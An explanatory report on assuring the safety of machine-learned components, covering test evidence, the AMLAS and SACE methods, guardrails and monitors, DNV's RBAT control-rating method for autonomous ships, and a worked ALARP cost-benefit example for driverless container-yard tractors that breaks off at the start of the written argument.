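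Testing a learned component is difficult partly because success on one input is weak evidence of success on similar inputs. Engineers test conventional software at the values where its behaviour should change and assume that it behaves predictably between them. A learned component can fail far from any such value. Testers can still treat its failures as random and count them, but the count applies only to the mix of inputs in the test.

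That mix often includes too few of the cases that matter most. Developers commonly split one dataset into training and test sets. If the dataset has no pedestrians in snow, neither set does, and the component can get a perfect score without being tested on them. Real data from a nuclear plant contains few sensor failures or plant faults, yet those may be when operators depend most on the component. Developers can oversample rare cases, but the raw success rate then no longer describes ordinary use, so they have to reweight it by how often each kind of case occurs.

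Conditions also change after the test, as when a camera lens gets dirty or a site alters its lighting. The most disruptive change may be an update to the component itself. Engineers can usually show which parts of a conventional program an update affects, but retraining can change a learned component's behaviour on any input, including ones it used to handle correctly. Adelard therefore expects extensive retesting after each modification. If a developer retrains a component after 3,000 perfect trials, those trials do not count towards the new version.

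Adelard adds that people have to label or review most test cases, which limits the number of cases. Another AI model could do some of this work cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the component under test, and the tester would then record those mistakes as successes.

### What the York methods add

York researchers have tried to make the evidence more systematic. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) explains how two of their methods fit together. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings, and AMLAS covers each machine-learned component inside it.

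*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the six stages of AMLAS using the example of a car's road-sign detector. The developer defines the detector's role and the hazards it could contribute to, and turns the car's safety requirements into requirements for the detector. The developer uses these to set requirements for the data, trains the detector on that data, and checks it on inputs it has not seen. Finally, the developer checks that the detector still meets its requirements inside the car.

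Starting from the hazard changes what counts as a good result. A detector may correctly read a sign meant for a motorway exit but assign it to the motorway itself, making the car brake sharply. The reading would still count as a success in an accuracy score. Paterson and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from performance and reliability. A detector that often misreads parking signs may be safer than a more accurate one that occasionally misses a stop sign.

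SACE covers what happens when the system leaves its operating domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. For example, a flash flood may put a self-driving car outside its domain before it can stop. Hawkins and colleagues want the developer to show that the car recognises the boundary and has a strategy for reducing the risk beyond it. They also want the developer to justify the choice of test scenarios, which should include rare ones and combinations of conditions.

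Evidence that a control is effective can come from tests, simulation and formal proof, which are worth combining because their weaknesses differ. Tests on the real system are the most relevant but can never cover every case. Simulation adds further cases at low cost, including dangerous ones, but the developer then has to show that the simulated world behaves like the real one. A formal proof covers every case within a mathematical model but proves nothing about what the model leaves out.

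These methods make it much harder to overlook a gap and give an inspector something specific to challenge, but they do not turn the evidence into a probability. Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and AMLAS deals mainly with components trained on labelled examples, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) think that extending conventional methods may partly close the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems.

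### Guardrails

If nobody can show that a learned component is reliable enough, the remaining option is to put other controls around it, which people in AI often call guardrails. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), an announcement of a paper on the subject, asked whether the idea of guardrails is too simple and how safety engineering could supply more specific controls, especially for general-purpose AI. The doubt is justified because the term covers measures of very different strength.

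The strongest guardrails limit what the component can do, whatever its output. A robot in a locked enclosure cannot hit a passer-by outside, and an interlock can stop an AI controller from opening a valve too far. Engineers can assess such limits with ordinary methods because they contain no learned components. Another strong arrangement is to have a conventional program check the AI's proposals, such as designs that engineers can model, before anyone acts on them. Adelard points out that this can be acceptable even if most of the proposals are bad.

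For many tasks no conventional check exists. If a simple program could tell whether every pedestrian detection was right, the developer would use that program in the first place. The guardrail then has to be a monitor that looks for signs of trouble. Adelard describes three kinds:

- Environment monitors check that the inputs are of a kind the component can handle. Simple limits on speed or location are easy to check, but a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images usually depends on the same training data as the component. Adelard advises against relying heavily on it.
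- Health monitors look at the component's internal state, often through a confidence score. A score of 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance of being right, and Adelard rejects its use in reliability calculations.
- Behaviour monitors check the outputs against bounds known to be safe. Tight bounds are easier to justify but give up some of the benefit of using AI.

Hawkins and colleagues want the monitor to be independent of what it monitors, but allow it to take the same inputs. Both could then fail for the same reason, for example if low sun blinds a camera they share. In one of their examples, a robot fails to detect translucent walls, and the remedy is to add a different type of sensor.

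A monitor's overall accuracy can hide such failures. Suppose a component makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 decisions. Its monitor misses 50 of them and raises 50 false alarms, so it is right 99% of the time. Yet 50 dangerous errors get through, or 1 in every 200 decisions. Multiplying the two 1% error rates would predict only 1 in 10,000, because that calculation ignores the monitor's tendency to fail on the same inputs as the component. The useful measure is the share of the component's dangerous errors that the monitor catches, which here is half.

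Measuring that share is hard because only the component's errors count as trials. By the rule of three, a developer who wants to show that the monitor misses no more than 1 error in 10 needs about 30 errors, all of them caught. Collecting that many takes about 3,000 decisions if the component errs once in 100, and about 3 million if it errs once in 100,000. Developers can provoke errors artificially, but then have to show that the monitor would catch natural ones equally well. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems in which in-service monitoring prompts the developer to renew the safety evidence. This helps keep an estimate current, but the errors a monitor misses may also be missing from its logs, so the developer needs another source, such as incident reports or checks on a random sample of decisions.

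To complete an ALARP argument, the duty holder has to explain why the AI is preferable to a conventional component, even if its outputs are bounded. Adelard observes that a random number generator could also produce outputs within safe limits. One valid reason for using the AI is that it prevents a larger risk than it introduces. For example, a robot that occasionally drops a tool inside a sealed cell may be safer than sending a person in.

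## Rating controls instead of estimating accident frequency

In a risk matrix for a crewless ship, severity is fairly easy to rate, since a collision with a passenger ferry can kill people no matter who or what is steering, but likelihood is mostly guesswork because a new design has no accident record. The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) replaces most of the likelihood rating with a rating of the ship's controls. DNV, a Norwegian company that sets technical standards for ships and certifies them, developed RBAT for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) between 2020 and 2024.

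### Why the likelihood is guesswork

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from records of many similar pumps wearing out, but software does not wear out. Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025), in *RBAT Part 3 Method development*, explain that a software fault is typically present from the start or introduced by a modification, and stays hidden until particular circumstances trigger it. Engineers call this a systematic failure, a category that also includes missing requirements and badly planned maintenance. DNV's experts concluded that probabilities are unsuitable for the whole category.

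That conclusion is slightly too strong, since testers can count a program's failures on a fixed mix of inputs. But there is rarely enough evidence about a new ship to use a risk matrix. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) includes a conventional matrix, mainly for hazards that do not come from software. In this matrix, a condition that could kill several people is a high risk unless its probability is below 1 in 1,000 a year. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 3,000 ship-years without the condition to support a probability that low, which would take a fleet of ten ferries 300 years.

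EMSA also wanted national authorities to judge similar designs in the same way. When the project began, there were no specific rules for autonomous ships, so each country had to assess designs individually. EMSA warned that different interpretations could produce different levels of safety. In 2023 the EU prepared to propose the method to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, in the European Commission's draft *Union submission to the 107th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee*.

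### From the ship's tasks to its worst accidents

An RBAT assessment has 19 steps. The analyst first divides the ship's mission into phases, the phases into operations, and the operations into tasks small enough for one person or one piece of software to perform. Arriving in port, for example, involves docking, which involves manoeuvring, which involves adjusting the ship's speed. For each task, the analyst records who or what performs it and which other systems it depends on, such as the power supply.

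The analyst then looks for unsafe conditions by applying eight prompts to each task. If the task is to slow the ship, for example, it might not slow down at all, slow down too late, slow down too little, or slow down when it should not. The other four prompts cover a command that stops too soon, one that lasts too long, one that another system rejects, and a system that is not capable of the task. Combining the eight prompts with six types of cause, including hardware failures, systematic failures and sabotage, gives 48 possible combinations for each task. To keep the work manageable, the analyst merges combinations that lead to the same accident and call for the same controls.

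At this point an RBAT analyst estimates how much of the time a failure to slow down would be dangerous, whereas a conventional analyst would estimate how often the failure will happen. The ship can run aground only in shallow water, for example, and can hit a kayak only if one is nearby. This rating is called exposure and is based on a similar one in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard. Exposure is low if the dangerous circumstances are present for less than 1% of the operating time in that phase of the mission, medium from 1% to 10%, and high above 10%.

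Severity has five levels, from a single minor injury to more than one death. The analyst assumes that nothing stops the accident, but takes account of operating restrictions such as speed limits. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe a ship that loses control in a harbour where it keeps below 5 knots. Hitting another ship at that speed may seriously injure people but probably won't kill anyone, while hitting a rowing boat may kill several people.

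In this example, exposure to rowing boats is medium, while exposure to other ships is high. The small boats may still be the bigger problem, because a kayak may not show up on radar, so fewer controls can detect it in time. A matrix that covered only the most spectacular accident, a collision between two ships, would leave out this problem.

### Which controls earn credit

The analyst first checks whether the system that performs the task can detect its own faults and recover from them, for example by switching to a spare computer. The analyst gives this recovery only limited credit, because a software fault that causes the unsafe condition may also disable the recovery.

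Next, the analyst nominates up to four further controls, which RBAT calls mitigation measures. Each must be able to deal with the original problem, assuming the earlier controls had no effect. Suppose a fault in the automatic positioning system drives a ship away from its station, and the first control is an operator taking over the thrusters manually. The second control must then be able to stop a ship that is still under power.

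A control earns credit only if it meets five criteria:

- Its design allows it to prevent the accident.
- It is available and in working order.
- It will still work after the unsafe condition has arisen.
- It is independent of the system that failed and of the other controls.
- Any person it relies on can notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in the time available.

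Independence is often the hardest to establish. Two satellite receivers from different manufacturers may give the same wrong position because their designers worked from very similar requirements. An inertial system, which tracks the ship's own movements, is a better check because it works on a different principle. A remote operator can take part in several controls, but the analyst may count only as many of them as there are independent ways of detecting the problem. Three emergency procedures that all begin with the same alarm therefore count as one control if detection is the main difficulty.

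The fifth criterion depends heavily on how the operator works. An operator who watches a ship continuously may notice that it is heading for rocks even if no alarm sounds, but one who waits for alarms will miss a silent failure and, after an alarm, needs time to find out what is happening. Kvinnesland and colleagues expect this passive supervision to lower the effectiveness rating by one level in many scenarios.

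Staffing can change a ship's rating even if its equipment stays the same. If one operator supervises two ships that enter port together, controls that depend on constant attention may lose their credit. The company can stagger the arrivals or redesign the ships so that no control needs constant attention.

### The effectiveness scale and the risk level

The effectiveness rating depends mainly on the number of credited controls. Each credited control must be able to prevent the accident, whatever caused the unsafe condition. Without built-in recovery, the rating is one level lower, except at the bottom of the scale. On this scale, "moderate" ranks below "medium".

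| Independent controls with credit | Rating with built-in recovery | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | Low |
| 1 | Medium | Moderate |
| 2 | High | Medium |
| 3 | Very high | High |
| 4 | Extremely high | Very high |

The analyst finds the risk level using one of three grids, for low, medium or high exposure. Each grid combines severity with effectiveness. A more severe outcome or greater exposure requires more controls to reach the same risk level.

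Kvinnesland and colleagues then apply ALARP. The operator must reduce a high risk whatever the cost and a medium risk as far as reasonably practicable, but need not reduce a low risk further. New measures can include a safer design, another independent control or a tighter operating restriction.

This version of ALARP is weaker than the British one in three ways. It requires no further action on low risks, while HSE expects duty holders to take cheap precautions even then. It also requires only that the cost of a control should not be disproportionate to the benefit, whereas the British test of "gross" disproportion is biased towards safety. Finally, a medium risk may be acceptable if the same failure would be no less dangerous on a normally crewed ship. Like the French railway principle, this relies on comparison with what already exists rather than a search for further controls. A British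 duty holder could use RBAT's ratings but would have to add a proper ALARP argument.

### A ship without a voyage plan

In one of Kvinnesland and colleagues' examples, a ship has no valid voyage plan. Without controls, the ship might take an arbitrary course and run aground. The first defence is built-in recovery, in which the designers choose a format for voyage plans that lets the navigation system recognise an invalid one and hold the ship in position.

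The analyst nominates three further controls:

- The navigation system steers away or holds position when the grounding and collision avoidance system detects danger.
- A remote operator sees the danger on a camera, radar or electronic chart and does the same.
- The electronic chart raises a grounding alarm. If the operator does not respond within a set time, the navigation system holds the ship in position.

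Crediting all three controls would make effectiveness very high. But the first and third might fail from a common cause, so the analyst credits only the first two. That makes effectiveness high and the risk medium.

The ship also has a joystick backup, direct command of the thrusters and an emergency shutdown, but none of them receives credit here because the ship can still steer normally. The difficulty is noticing that it is going the wrong way, and these controls do not help the operator do that.

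The analyst records an assumption and an action alongside the rating. The assumption is that the voyage planning system is separate from the navigation system, so that an error in one cannot spread to the other through shared memory, processor time or data connections. If this is wrong, the first control may no longer be credited and effectiveness could fall to medium. The action is to study possible common causes in more detail, which might allow the third control to be credited later.

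A reviewer could also question why the navigation system appears in both the built-in recovery and the first control. RBAT normally forbids this, but allows it if the control is used often enough that the crew or operators would already know about a fault, and if the two defences detect the problem independently. The designers would have to provide evidence for both conditions.

### What the trials found

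EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on specific cases of MASS concepts* (2022) describes how DNV tried an earlier version of the method, which rated only severity and effectiveness, on three imaginary fleets. The fleets were three uncrewed cargo ships, ten small uncrewed passenger ferries in Oslo, and three car ferries with a crew on the bridge but engineers ashore. Five DNV employees assessed the fleets in three half-day workshops and finished the remaining tasks at their desks.

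The small ferries produced the most worrying result. The team considered a navigation system that gives a wrong instruction within the normal range, so no alarm sounds. The remote operator, who is supervising passively, would not notice. No independent control would act, which left only the ferry's built-in recovery, and the team rated the risk high.

For the cargo ship, the team considered a hardware fault that stops the ship from detecting other vessels. An operator was watching continuously and could intervene, and the ship could also hold its position or drop anchor. Together, these three controls were very highly effective, but the risk was still medium because a collision might kill several people.

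Most scenarios with safety consequences had multiple deaths as their worst case, and the team found it hard to establish more than two independent controls. The results therefore clustered in one part of the risk table, and the method did not separate serious risks from less serious ones as well as DNV wanted. The current version counts operating restrictions in the severity rating and also includes exposure. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that assessing controls remained the most challenging part of the process in later tests and real projects.

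The level of detail in the analysis also affected the results. A team that analyses "navigation" as a single task has to assume that any of the many systems involved may have failed, which leaves few independent controls. More controls count as independent if the team analyses "detecting vessels" separately. DNV recommends starting with broad tasks and looking more closely at those with unacceptable ratings. This saves effort, but the closer analysis can improve a ship's rating even if nothing on the ship has changed.

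The trials provide good evidence that the method can expose a weakness such as passive supervision of a silent failure, but much weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable. The company that designed the method also ran the trials, and it did not have two teams rate the same ship separately to see whether they agreed. It also left out the final part of the method, where ALARP applies, saying it contained nothing new.

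### Two related proposals

Leveson, whose criticism of safety cases prompted the debate about confirmation bias, proposed in 2019 to replace likelihood in the risk matrix with the strength of potential controls. These include controls that could still be added, while RBAT normally credits only those in the planned design. Suppose an early design has no protection against a runaway thruster, but the designers could easily add an independent switch to cut its power. RBAT would rate the design poorly until they added the switch. Leveson's scale would rate the hazard favorably because a strong control is available.

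Leveson's scale is therefore better suited to choosing between early designs, when few controls exist and designers want to avoid hazards they could not control later. It would mislead as a measure of residual risk because it gives credit for controls that nobody has fitted.

DNV researchers have proposed a method that does not count controls. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes an attempt to write a single safety argument for the navigation of an autonomous ferry. The argument needed too many claims with too many connections between them, and some of the companies involved did not necessarily want to share all their technical details. The researchers therefore divided the problem into "contracts", one for each part of the system. Each contract lists what the part guarantees and the assumptions the guarantee depends on.

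On the ferry, for example, the motion planner's contract guarantees that the planner will choose a safe next position. This guarantee assumes that the planner has a valid route and receives data about every obstacle, and that the positioning system will move the ferry where the planner directs. Other contracts have to guarantee each of these assumptions. The analyst then asks whether a guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true, and whether an assumption could be false even though the guarantee that should support it holds.

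McGeorge and Glomsrud argue that risk comes from uncertainty about the answers. In their view, the risk would be zero if everyone could be certain that the contracts held, but they accept that this never happens in practice and that the contracts themselves may be wrong. They also avoid safety integrity levels and similar scales, because technology changes too fast for past experience to validate them. Instead, they would directly judge the strength of the argument for each guarantee.

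The missing voyage plan shows how the two DNV methods complement each other. With RBAT, the analyst asks what would save a ship that has no valid plan, while with contracts the analyst asks who guaranteed a valid route and how that guarantee might fail. In the ferry example, the company deploying the ferry gives the guarantee, so the analyst would examine how its staff prepare and check routes. RBAT gives no credit for such preventive work unless the developer makes a special case for it. But the contracts do not produce a risk level, so an operator with twenty doubtful guarantees and a limited budget still has to decide which ones matter most.

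### The case for rating controls

The main advantage of a control rating is that a reviewer can check much of it against the design. For example, an engineer can read the drawings or disconnect a sensor to find out whether the chart alarm and the collision avoidance system use separate sensors, as claimed. A national authority has almost nothing to inspect if the claim is instead that the navigation software will fail once in 10,000 years.

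Rating controls also helps improve the design. When an analyst rejects a control because it shares a computer with the system that failed, the designer knows what to change. The duty holder can use the record of rejected and uncredited controls to begin the search for further controls that an ALARP argument requires. An invented probability would be less useful for finding improvements and might hide the shared computer.

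These ratings still involve a lot of judgement. Under RBAT, analysts credit a control when they feel confident that it meets the criteria, and they can be wrong. One especially demanding criterion is that the control should work whatever caused the problem. An operator's camera may reveal a navigation error, but a fire or a cyberattack could disable both the camera and the navigation system. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend being strict early in the design, because it is easier to restore credit later than to discover that an important control should never have received it.

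### What a rating leaves out

Counting controls still involves an assumption about probability. Kvinnesland and colleagues base the rule of one level per control on IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for automatic protection, whose safety integrity levels rise in tenfold steps. They also allow two levels for an emergency stop that meets a stricter machinery standard. One level of effectiveness therefore implicitly stands for roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.

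The assumption can rank controls in the wrong order. Suppose a ship has built-in recovery and two independent controls that each fail 1 time in 5. Both fail together 1 time in 25, and the ship's effectiveness rating is high. A second ship has one control that fails 1 time in 1,000. By default its rating is only medium, although its control lets through one-fortieth as many accidents. The second ship's designers can argue for extra credit, but they have to show how rarely the control fails, which is the kind of figure the rating was meant to make unnecessary.

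Rating controls can also lead to overspending. In the 2022 trials, three independent controls were not enough to bring a potentially fatal collision below medium risk, and the team did not consider how often the initial failure would occur. Exposure corrects this only in part, because it measures how often other vessels are nearby, not whether the detection system fails every month or once in a thousand years. By default, a company gets no better rating for making its software much more reliable, so it may spend money on another backup when better software would have prevented more accidents.

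Ratings also cannot be added together. If an analyst splits one medium risk into two scenarios, each may still be rated medium, although each contains only part of the original risk. An assessment with fifty medium risks does not show whether a passenger's total risk is below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The duty holder needs a numerical estimate for that, even a rough one.

Whether the cost of a further control is grossly disproportionate to its benefit also depends on accident frequency. Suppose that one fault occurs every 10 years and another every 1,000 years. Either could kill several people, and in each case the existing controls fail 1 time in 100. The first fault leads to an accident about once in 1,000 years and the second about once in 100,000 years. If exposure is the same, both have the same RBAT rating, but a further control would prevent a hundred times as many deaths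 in the first case. The law might therefore require the owner to fit it in the first case but not in the second.

The owner can decide without knowing the exact frequency. The owner first calculates how often the fault would have to occur for the control to be required, then checks whether the evidence rules out a rate that high. If that rate is once in 50 ship-years, the owner needs about 150 ship-years without the fault, which a fleet of ten could collect in 15 years. An owner without such a record or other good evidence that the fault is rarer should fit the control.

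## A worked example: from a list of controls to an ALARP argument

This example uses an invented container yard and round numbers that are easy to check. A port company runs driverless tractors that pull containers between the quay and the storage stacks. Forty people work in the yard, many of them on foot. About twice a year, a tractor and a person on foot end up on a collision course. A camera-based system detects the person and applies the brakes, but it fails 1 time in 50. One strike in 10 is fatal. The tractors will last ten years.

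- Expected deaths: 2 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.004 a year
- Average risk to a worker: 0.004 ÷ 40 = 1 in 10,000 a year
- Expected deaths over ten years: 0.04
- Value of the whole remaining risk, at £2 million per prevented death: £80,000

The average risk is a tenth of the upper limit for workers, which is 1 in 1,000 a year, so it is tolerable if the owner can show that it is ALARP. HSE also wants the risk assessed for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed. If ten workers who secure the containers face 80% of the conflicts, each has a risk of about 1 in 3,000 a year, or about a third of the limit.

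The owner uses a disproportion factor of 10. This is stricter than the factor of up to 3 that John Locke suggested for workers.

### The list of controls

The consultancy BMT (2021) recommends judging each further control on its technical feasibility, cost, time to implement and risk reduction. The owner's table also has columns for evidence and new risks. Each percentage is the share of the current risk that the control would remove if it were the only one added.

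| Control | Risk removed | Cost over ten years | Feasibility | Evidence needed | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fences and gates | 90% | £150,000 | Six months to build; takes space beside the lanes | Records from similar yards; a count of who must still go inside | Builders work near tractors; a fence could trap someone |
| Independent laser stop | 95% | £60,000 | Three months to fit; needs regular cleaning | Trials in conditions where the camera fails | False stops, after which someone walks out to restart the tractor |
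| Lower speed | 80% | £400,000 | Immediate; the yard moves fewer containers | Braking tests; injury data | Tractors spend longer on each trip |
| Remote supervisor | 50% (claimed) | £900,000 | Needs staff on every shift and a reliable video link | Trials with real supervisors; so far only the supplier's claim | Mistaken remote commands |

Feasibility needs its own column because money cannot solve every practical problem. If a fence would leave no room for an ambulance, the owner has to redesign it or drop it, however little it costs. The column also helps to check the cost. Nearly all of the £400,000 for a lower speed is lost business, but if the quay cranes are the bottleneck, the yard may lose very little by slowing its tractors.

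The laser also adds some risk, because a worker who walks out to restart a stopped tractor is exposed to the same hazard. The owner subtracts that risk from the laser's benefit. If false stops cause one extra conflict every two years, the laser's net effect falls from 95% to about 94%, which is too small a change to matter here.

The list assumes that the yard already follows relevant good practice. If an accepted standard for driverless yards called for fences, the owner could not use the calculations below to justify leaving them out.

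### Sorting the list

Most lists of controls are too long to analyse in full. Rushton and Finch report that duty holders normally sort the candidates into those with no prospect of being reasonably practicable, those they can assume are practicable, and borderline ones that need closer evaluation. In HSE's example of the two extremes, spending £1 million is obviously disproportionate if it saves five employees from bruised knees, and obviously proportionate if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

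Two other improvements are obvious. Repainting the worn crossings costs £500, and moving the tool store so that fewer people cross the lanes costs £2,000. The owner does both without studying their effectiveness, since a study could cost more than the work. The owner also keeps the estimate of two conflicts a year until the tractors' logs show a fall, so that these small improvements do not weaken the case for larger ones.

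At the other end of the list is the remote supervisor. Nobody knows whether the claimed 50% is right, and people often give supervisors too much credit. But suppose that the supervisor were perfect and removed the whole risk:

£900,000 ÷ £80,000 = 11

Even a perfect supervisor fails the test at a factor of 10, so the owner can reject a real one without studying how well supervisors perform. Rushton and Finch describe the same shortcut, which assumes that the measure removes all the risk. The shortcut can only justify rejecting a control, because a control that passes when assumed perfect may still fail at its real effectiveness.

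The margin is thin. If the owner pays the supervisor evenly over the ten years, discounting at HSE's rates lowers the ratio to 10.1. The £80,000 also excludes non-fatal injuries. Nine in 10 strikes are not fatal, so 0.36 non-fatal strikes are expected over ten years. HSE values preventing a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200 in 2003 prices. If every non-fatal strike were that serious, eliminating the whole risk would be worth about £155,000, and a supervisor who prevented every strike would cost only 5.8 times that amount.

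In *ALARPing risk reduction measures*, Davy, Turner and Craig (2019) allow for this kind of uncertainty when studying spills at EDF Energy's nuclear power stations. They keep an option for further assessment if its rough cost is below 150% of the highest cost its benefit could justify. Under that rule, the limit for a perfect supervisor would be £1.2 million, so that option would stay on the yard's list. The owner should therefore treat the refusal as provisional and repeat the calculation after choosing the other controls.

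### How the order changes the answer

The laser, the fences and the lower speed all pass when the owner compares each with the present yard.

| Control | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent laser stop | £76,000 | 0.8 |
| Fences and gates | £72,000 | 2.1 |
| Lower speed | £64,000 | 6.25 |

But these controls largely prevent the same strikes, and a strike can be prevented only once. The benefit of each therefore depends on what the owner has already fitted:

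- If the fences come first, they leave a risk worth £8,000. The laser removes £7,600 of it for £60,000, a ratio of 7.9, so the owner must fit both.
- If the laser comes first, it leaves a risk worth £4,000. The fences remove £3,600 of it for £150,000, a ratio of 42, so the owner may refuse them.
- If the owner assesses them as a package, they remove 99.5% of the risk, worth £79,600, for £210,000. The ratio is 2.6.

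Davy and colleagues found a larger effect at one of the power stations, where a pipe carrying hydrazine, a toxic chemical used to treat boiler water, could leak into the sea. Replacing it with a double-walled pipe would cost £25,000, and the risk reduction could justify spending up to £389,000. Containment around the existing pipe would cost £10,000 and could justify up to £428,000. Once either was in place, the other could justify only about £4,000. They recommended the containment, which was cheaper and removed slightly more risk.

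### Choosing a package

HSE tells its staff to compare each option with the present situation. It expects the duty holder to adopt the option or combination that leaves the least risk, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Read literally, this would require the owner to fit both the laser and the fences, because together they have a ratio of only 2.6.

The literal reading can justify wasteful controls. If the owner adds the lower speed as well, the three controls together cost £610,000 and remove 99.9% of the risk, a ratio of 7.6. The package still passes because the laser removes so much risk for its cost, even though the last £400,000 buys a risk reduction worth only £320.

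Davy and colleagues avoid this by checking what each option adds. At another station, two options cost £85,000 together and could justify spending £265,000. They left out a third option, even though all three together passed, because it would have cost another £20,000 but raised the justified spending by less than £2,000. This approach fits *Edwards* better than the literal reading does, because Asquith weighed the sacrifice a measure involves against the risk it would avert.

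Assessing controls one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose nobody had thought of the laser and the owner began with the lower speed, which passes with a ratio of 6.25. The fences would then have a ratio of 10.4, and the owner could refuse them. The owner would have spent £400,000 and left 20% of the risk, when the fences alone would have left 10% for £150,000.

The owner can avoid both mistakes by comparing whole packages and then checking whether each control is still worth having alongside the others. Removing the fences from the package of fences and laser saves £150,000 and adds risk valued at £3,600, so the owner may remove them. Removing the laser saves £60,000 and adds risk valued at £7,600. The saving is only 7.9 times the value of the added risk, so the laser has to stay. By these figures, the owner should fit the laser but not a full set of fences.

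Davy and colleagues suggest dropping any option that cannot be justified on its own, because other controls can only make it less effective. This is right for controls that prevent the same accidents, but not for controls that depend on each other. Suppose radio tags for the workers cost £20,000 and receivers for the tractors cost £30,000. Each is useless alone, so the owner would drop both. Together they cost £50,000 and might remove 70% of the risk, a benefit worth £56,000. The owner should list such parts as a single control.

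### Why the search still starts with elimination

Of the controls on the list, fences come closest to eliminating the hazard because they keep most people away from the tractors. The laser does better in the calculation, but its 95% is less likely to hold in practice. Rushton and Finch argue that controls near the top of the hierarchy are less prone to failures of management, which they regard as the usual reason several barriers fail together at a well-designed plant. If the company cuts its cleaning staff, for example, dirt could block both the camera and the laser in the same week, but it wouldn't affect the fences.

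Rushton and Finch also warn teams not to dismiss a modest control for fear that adopting it might look like admitting they needed a stronger one.

When the owner considers the fences seriously, they also ask what makes up the 10% of the risk that would remain. Miller points out that a barrier may be completely effective in some scenarios and useless in others, and that expressing its effectiveness as a percentage encourages people to treat the difference as chance. In the yard, the remaining risk is mainly to mechanics who go inside the fences to recover broken-down tractors, where no fence can protect them. The tractors' software can already halt every vehicle in a chosen zone, so the owner requires mechanics to use this function before they enter, which costs almost nothing.

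The owner doesn't have to fence the whole yard or none of it. HSE expects duty holders to check whether a control that is too expensive everywhere is reasonably practicable at places with a high risk or a low cost. Suppose that half of the conflicts happen at one crossing beside the canteen, where a fence and gate would cost £12,000:

- Risk left by the laser at the crossing: £4,000 ÷ 2 = £2,000
- Benefit of the fence there: 90% of £2,000 = £1,800
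- Ratio: £12,000 ÷ £1,800 = 6.7

The owner must therefore build this part. Fencing the rest of the yard would cost £138,000 for another £1,800 of benefit, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 77.

HSE recognises that adding a control to an existing plant often costs more than including it in a new design, so a new yard might need all the fences. If the fences cost only £30,000 as part of the original construction, their ratio after the laser would be 8.3, and the owner would have to build them.

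### How good the laser has to be

The decision not to fence the rest of the yard depends on the laser's effectiveness. Trials in clear weather provide little evidence of this, because the camera works then too. The owner needs to know how often the laser stops the tractor when the camera has failed, for example in heavy rain or low sun.

The two systems also use the same brakes. If more than 1 in 20 of the camera system's failures come from the brakes, the laser cannot remove 95% of the risk, however good its sensor is. The owner has to check the maintenance records as well as test the laser.

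The decision does not require the full 95%. Even if every non-fatal strike caused a permanently incapacitating injury, the ratio for the rest of the fencing would stay above 10 as long as the laser removed a little over 80% of the risk. By the rule of three, 20 trials without a miss would support a figure of 85%. Waiting for the camera to fail by chance 20 times would take about 1,000 staged encounters with a dummy. Recreating the conditions that blind the camera would be quicker, but the trials would be valid only if those conditions were typical of real failures.

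The number of conflicts is the other weak point. With the highest allowance for injuries, the refusal would no longer be justified if the yard outside the canteen crossing had four conflicts a year instead of one. The owner can easily check the number because the tractors can log every emergency stop for a person.

Miller would still distrust this calculation. The railway industry rejected automatic train protection on the basis of a ratio of 3.1, which Miller considers trivial compared with the possible error. Miller thinks a ratio would have to be many orders of magnitude above 1 to be credible, and that the reason for refusal would then be obvious without it. The yard example partly supports this view, because the best reason for leaving out the remaining fences is that the laser should already stop the tractor in almost every case. But the owner can use the calculation to work out how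 often the laser has to stop the tractor, and the trials can then test whether it does.

### A camera that fails 1 time in 5

The supplier would need about 150 trials without a failure to support its figure of 1 failure in 50. With 15 such trials, it could claim only that the camera fails at most 1 time in 5. If the true rate is 1 in 5, the risk is ten times higher than at 1 in 50.

| | Camera fails 1 in 50 | Camera fails 1 in 5 |
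|---|---|---|
| Average worker's yearly risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Value of the whole risk | £80,000 | £800,000 |
| Ratio for the laser | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Ratio for all the fences, after the laser | 42 | 4.2 |
| Ratio for the lower speed, after the laser | 125 | 12.5 |
| Ratio for a perfect supervisor, before other controls | 11 | 1.1 |
| Ratio for a perfect supervisor, after the laser | 225 | 22.5 |

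The average worker is now at the upper limit, and the ten most exposed workers face a risk of about 1 in 300 a year. That risk is intolerable, so the owner has to stop the tractors or reduce the risk at once. No cost-benefit analysis can justify carrying on as before.

The fences also change from optional to required. The owner can no longer rule out the supervisor at the start, but can still safely refuse that control because of the laser. An owner who relied on the supplier's figure without asking about the trials would have made the wrong decision about the fences, even though the calculation was correct.

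### The written argument

Fitting the laser will take three months, and the owner has to address the risk during that time before writing the argument. Running the tractors at the lower speed for those months would cost £10,000 and remove a risk worth £1,600. The cost is 6.25 times the benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the owner must do this even though a permanent speed reduction is grossly disproportionate once the laser works.

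With a camera that fails 1 time in 50, the argument could read:

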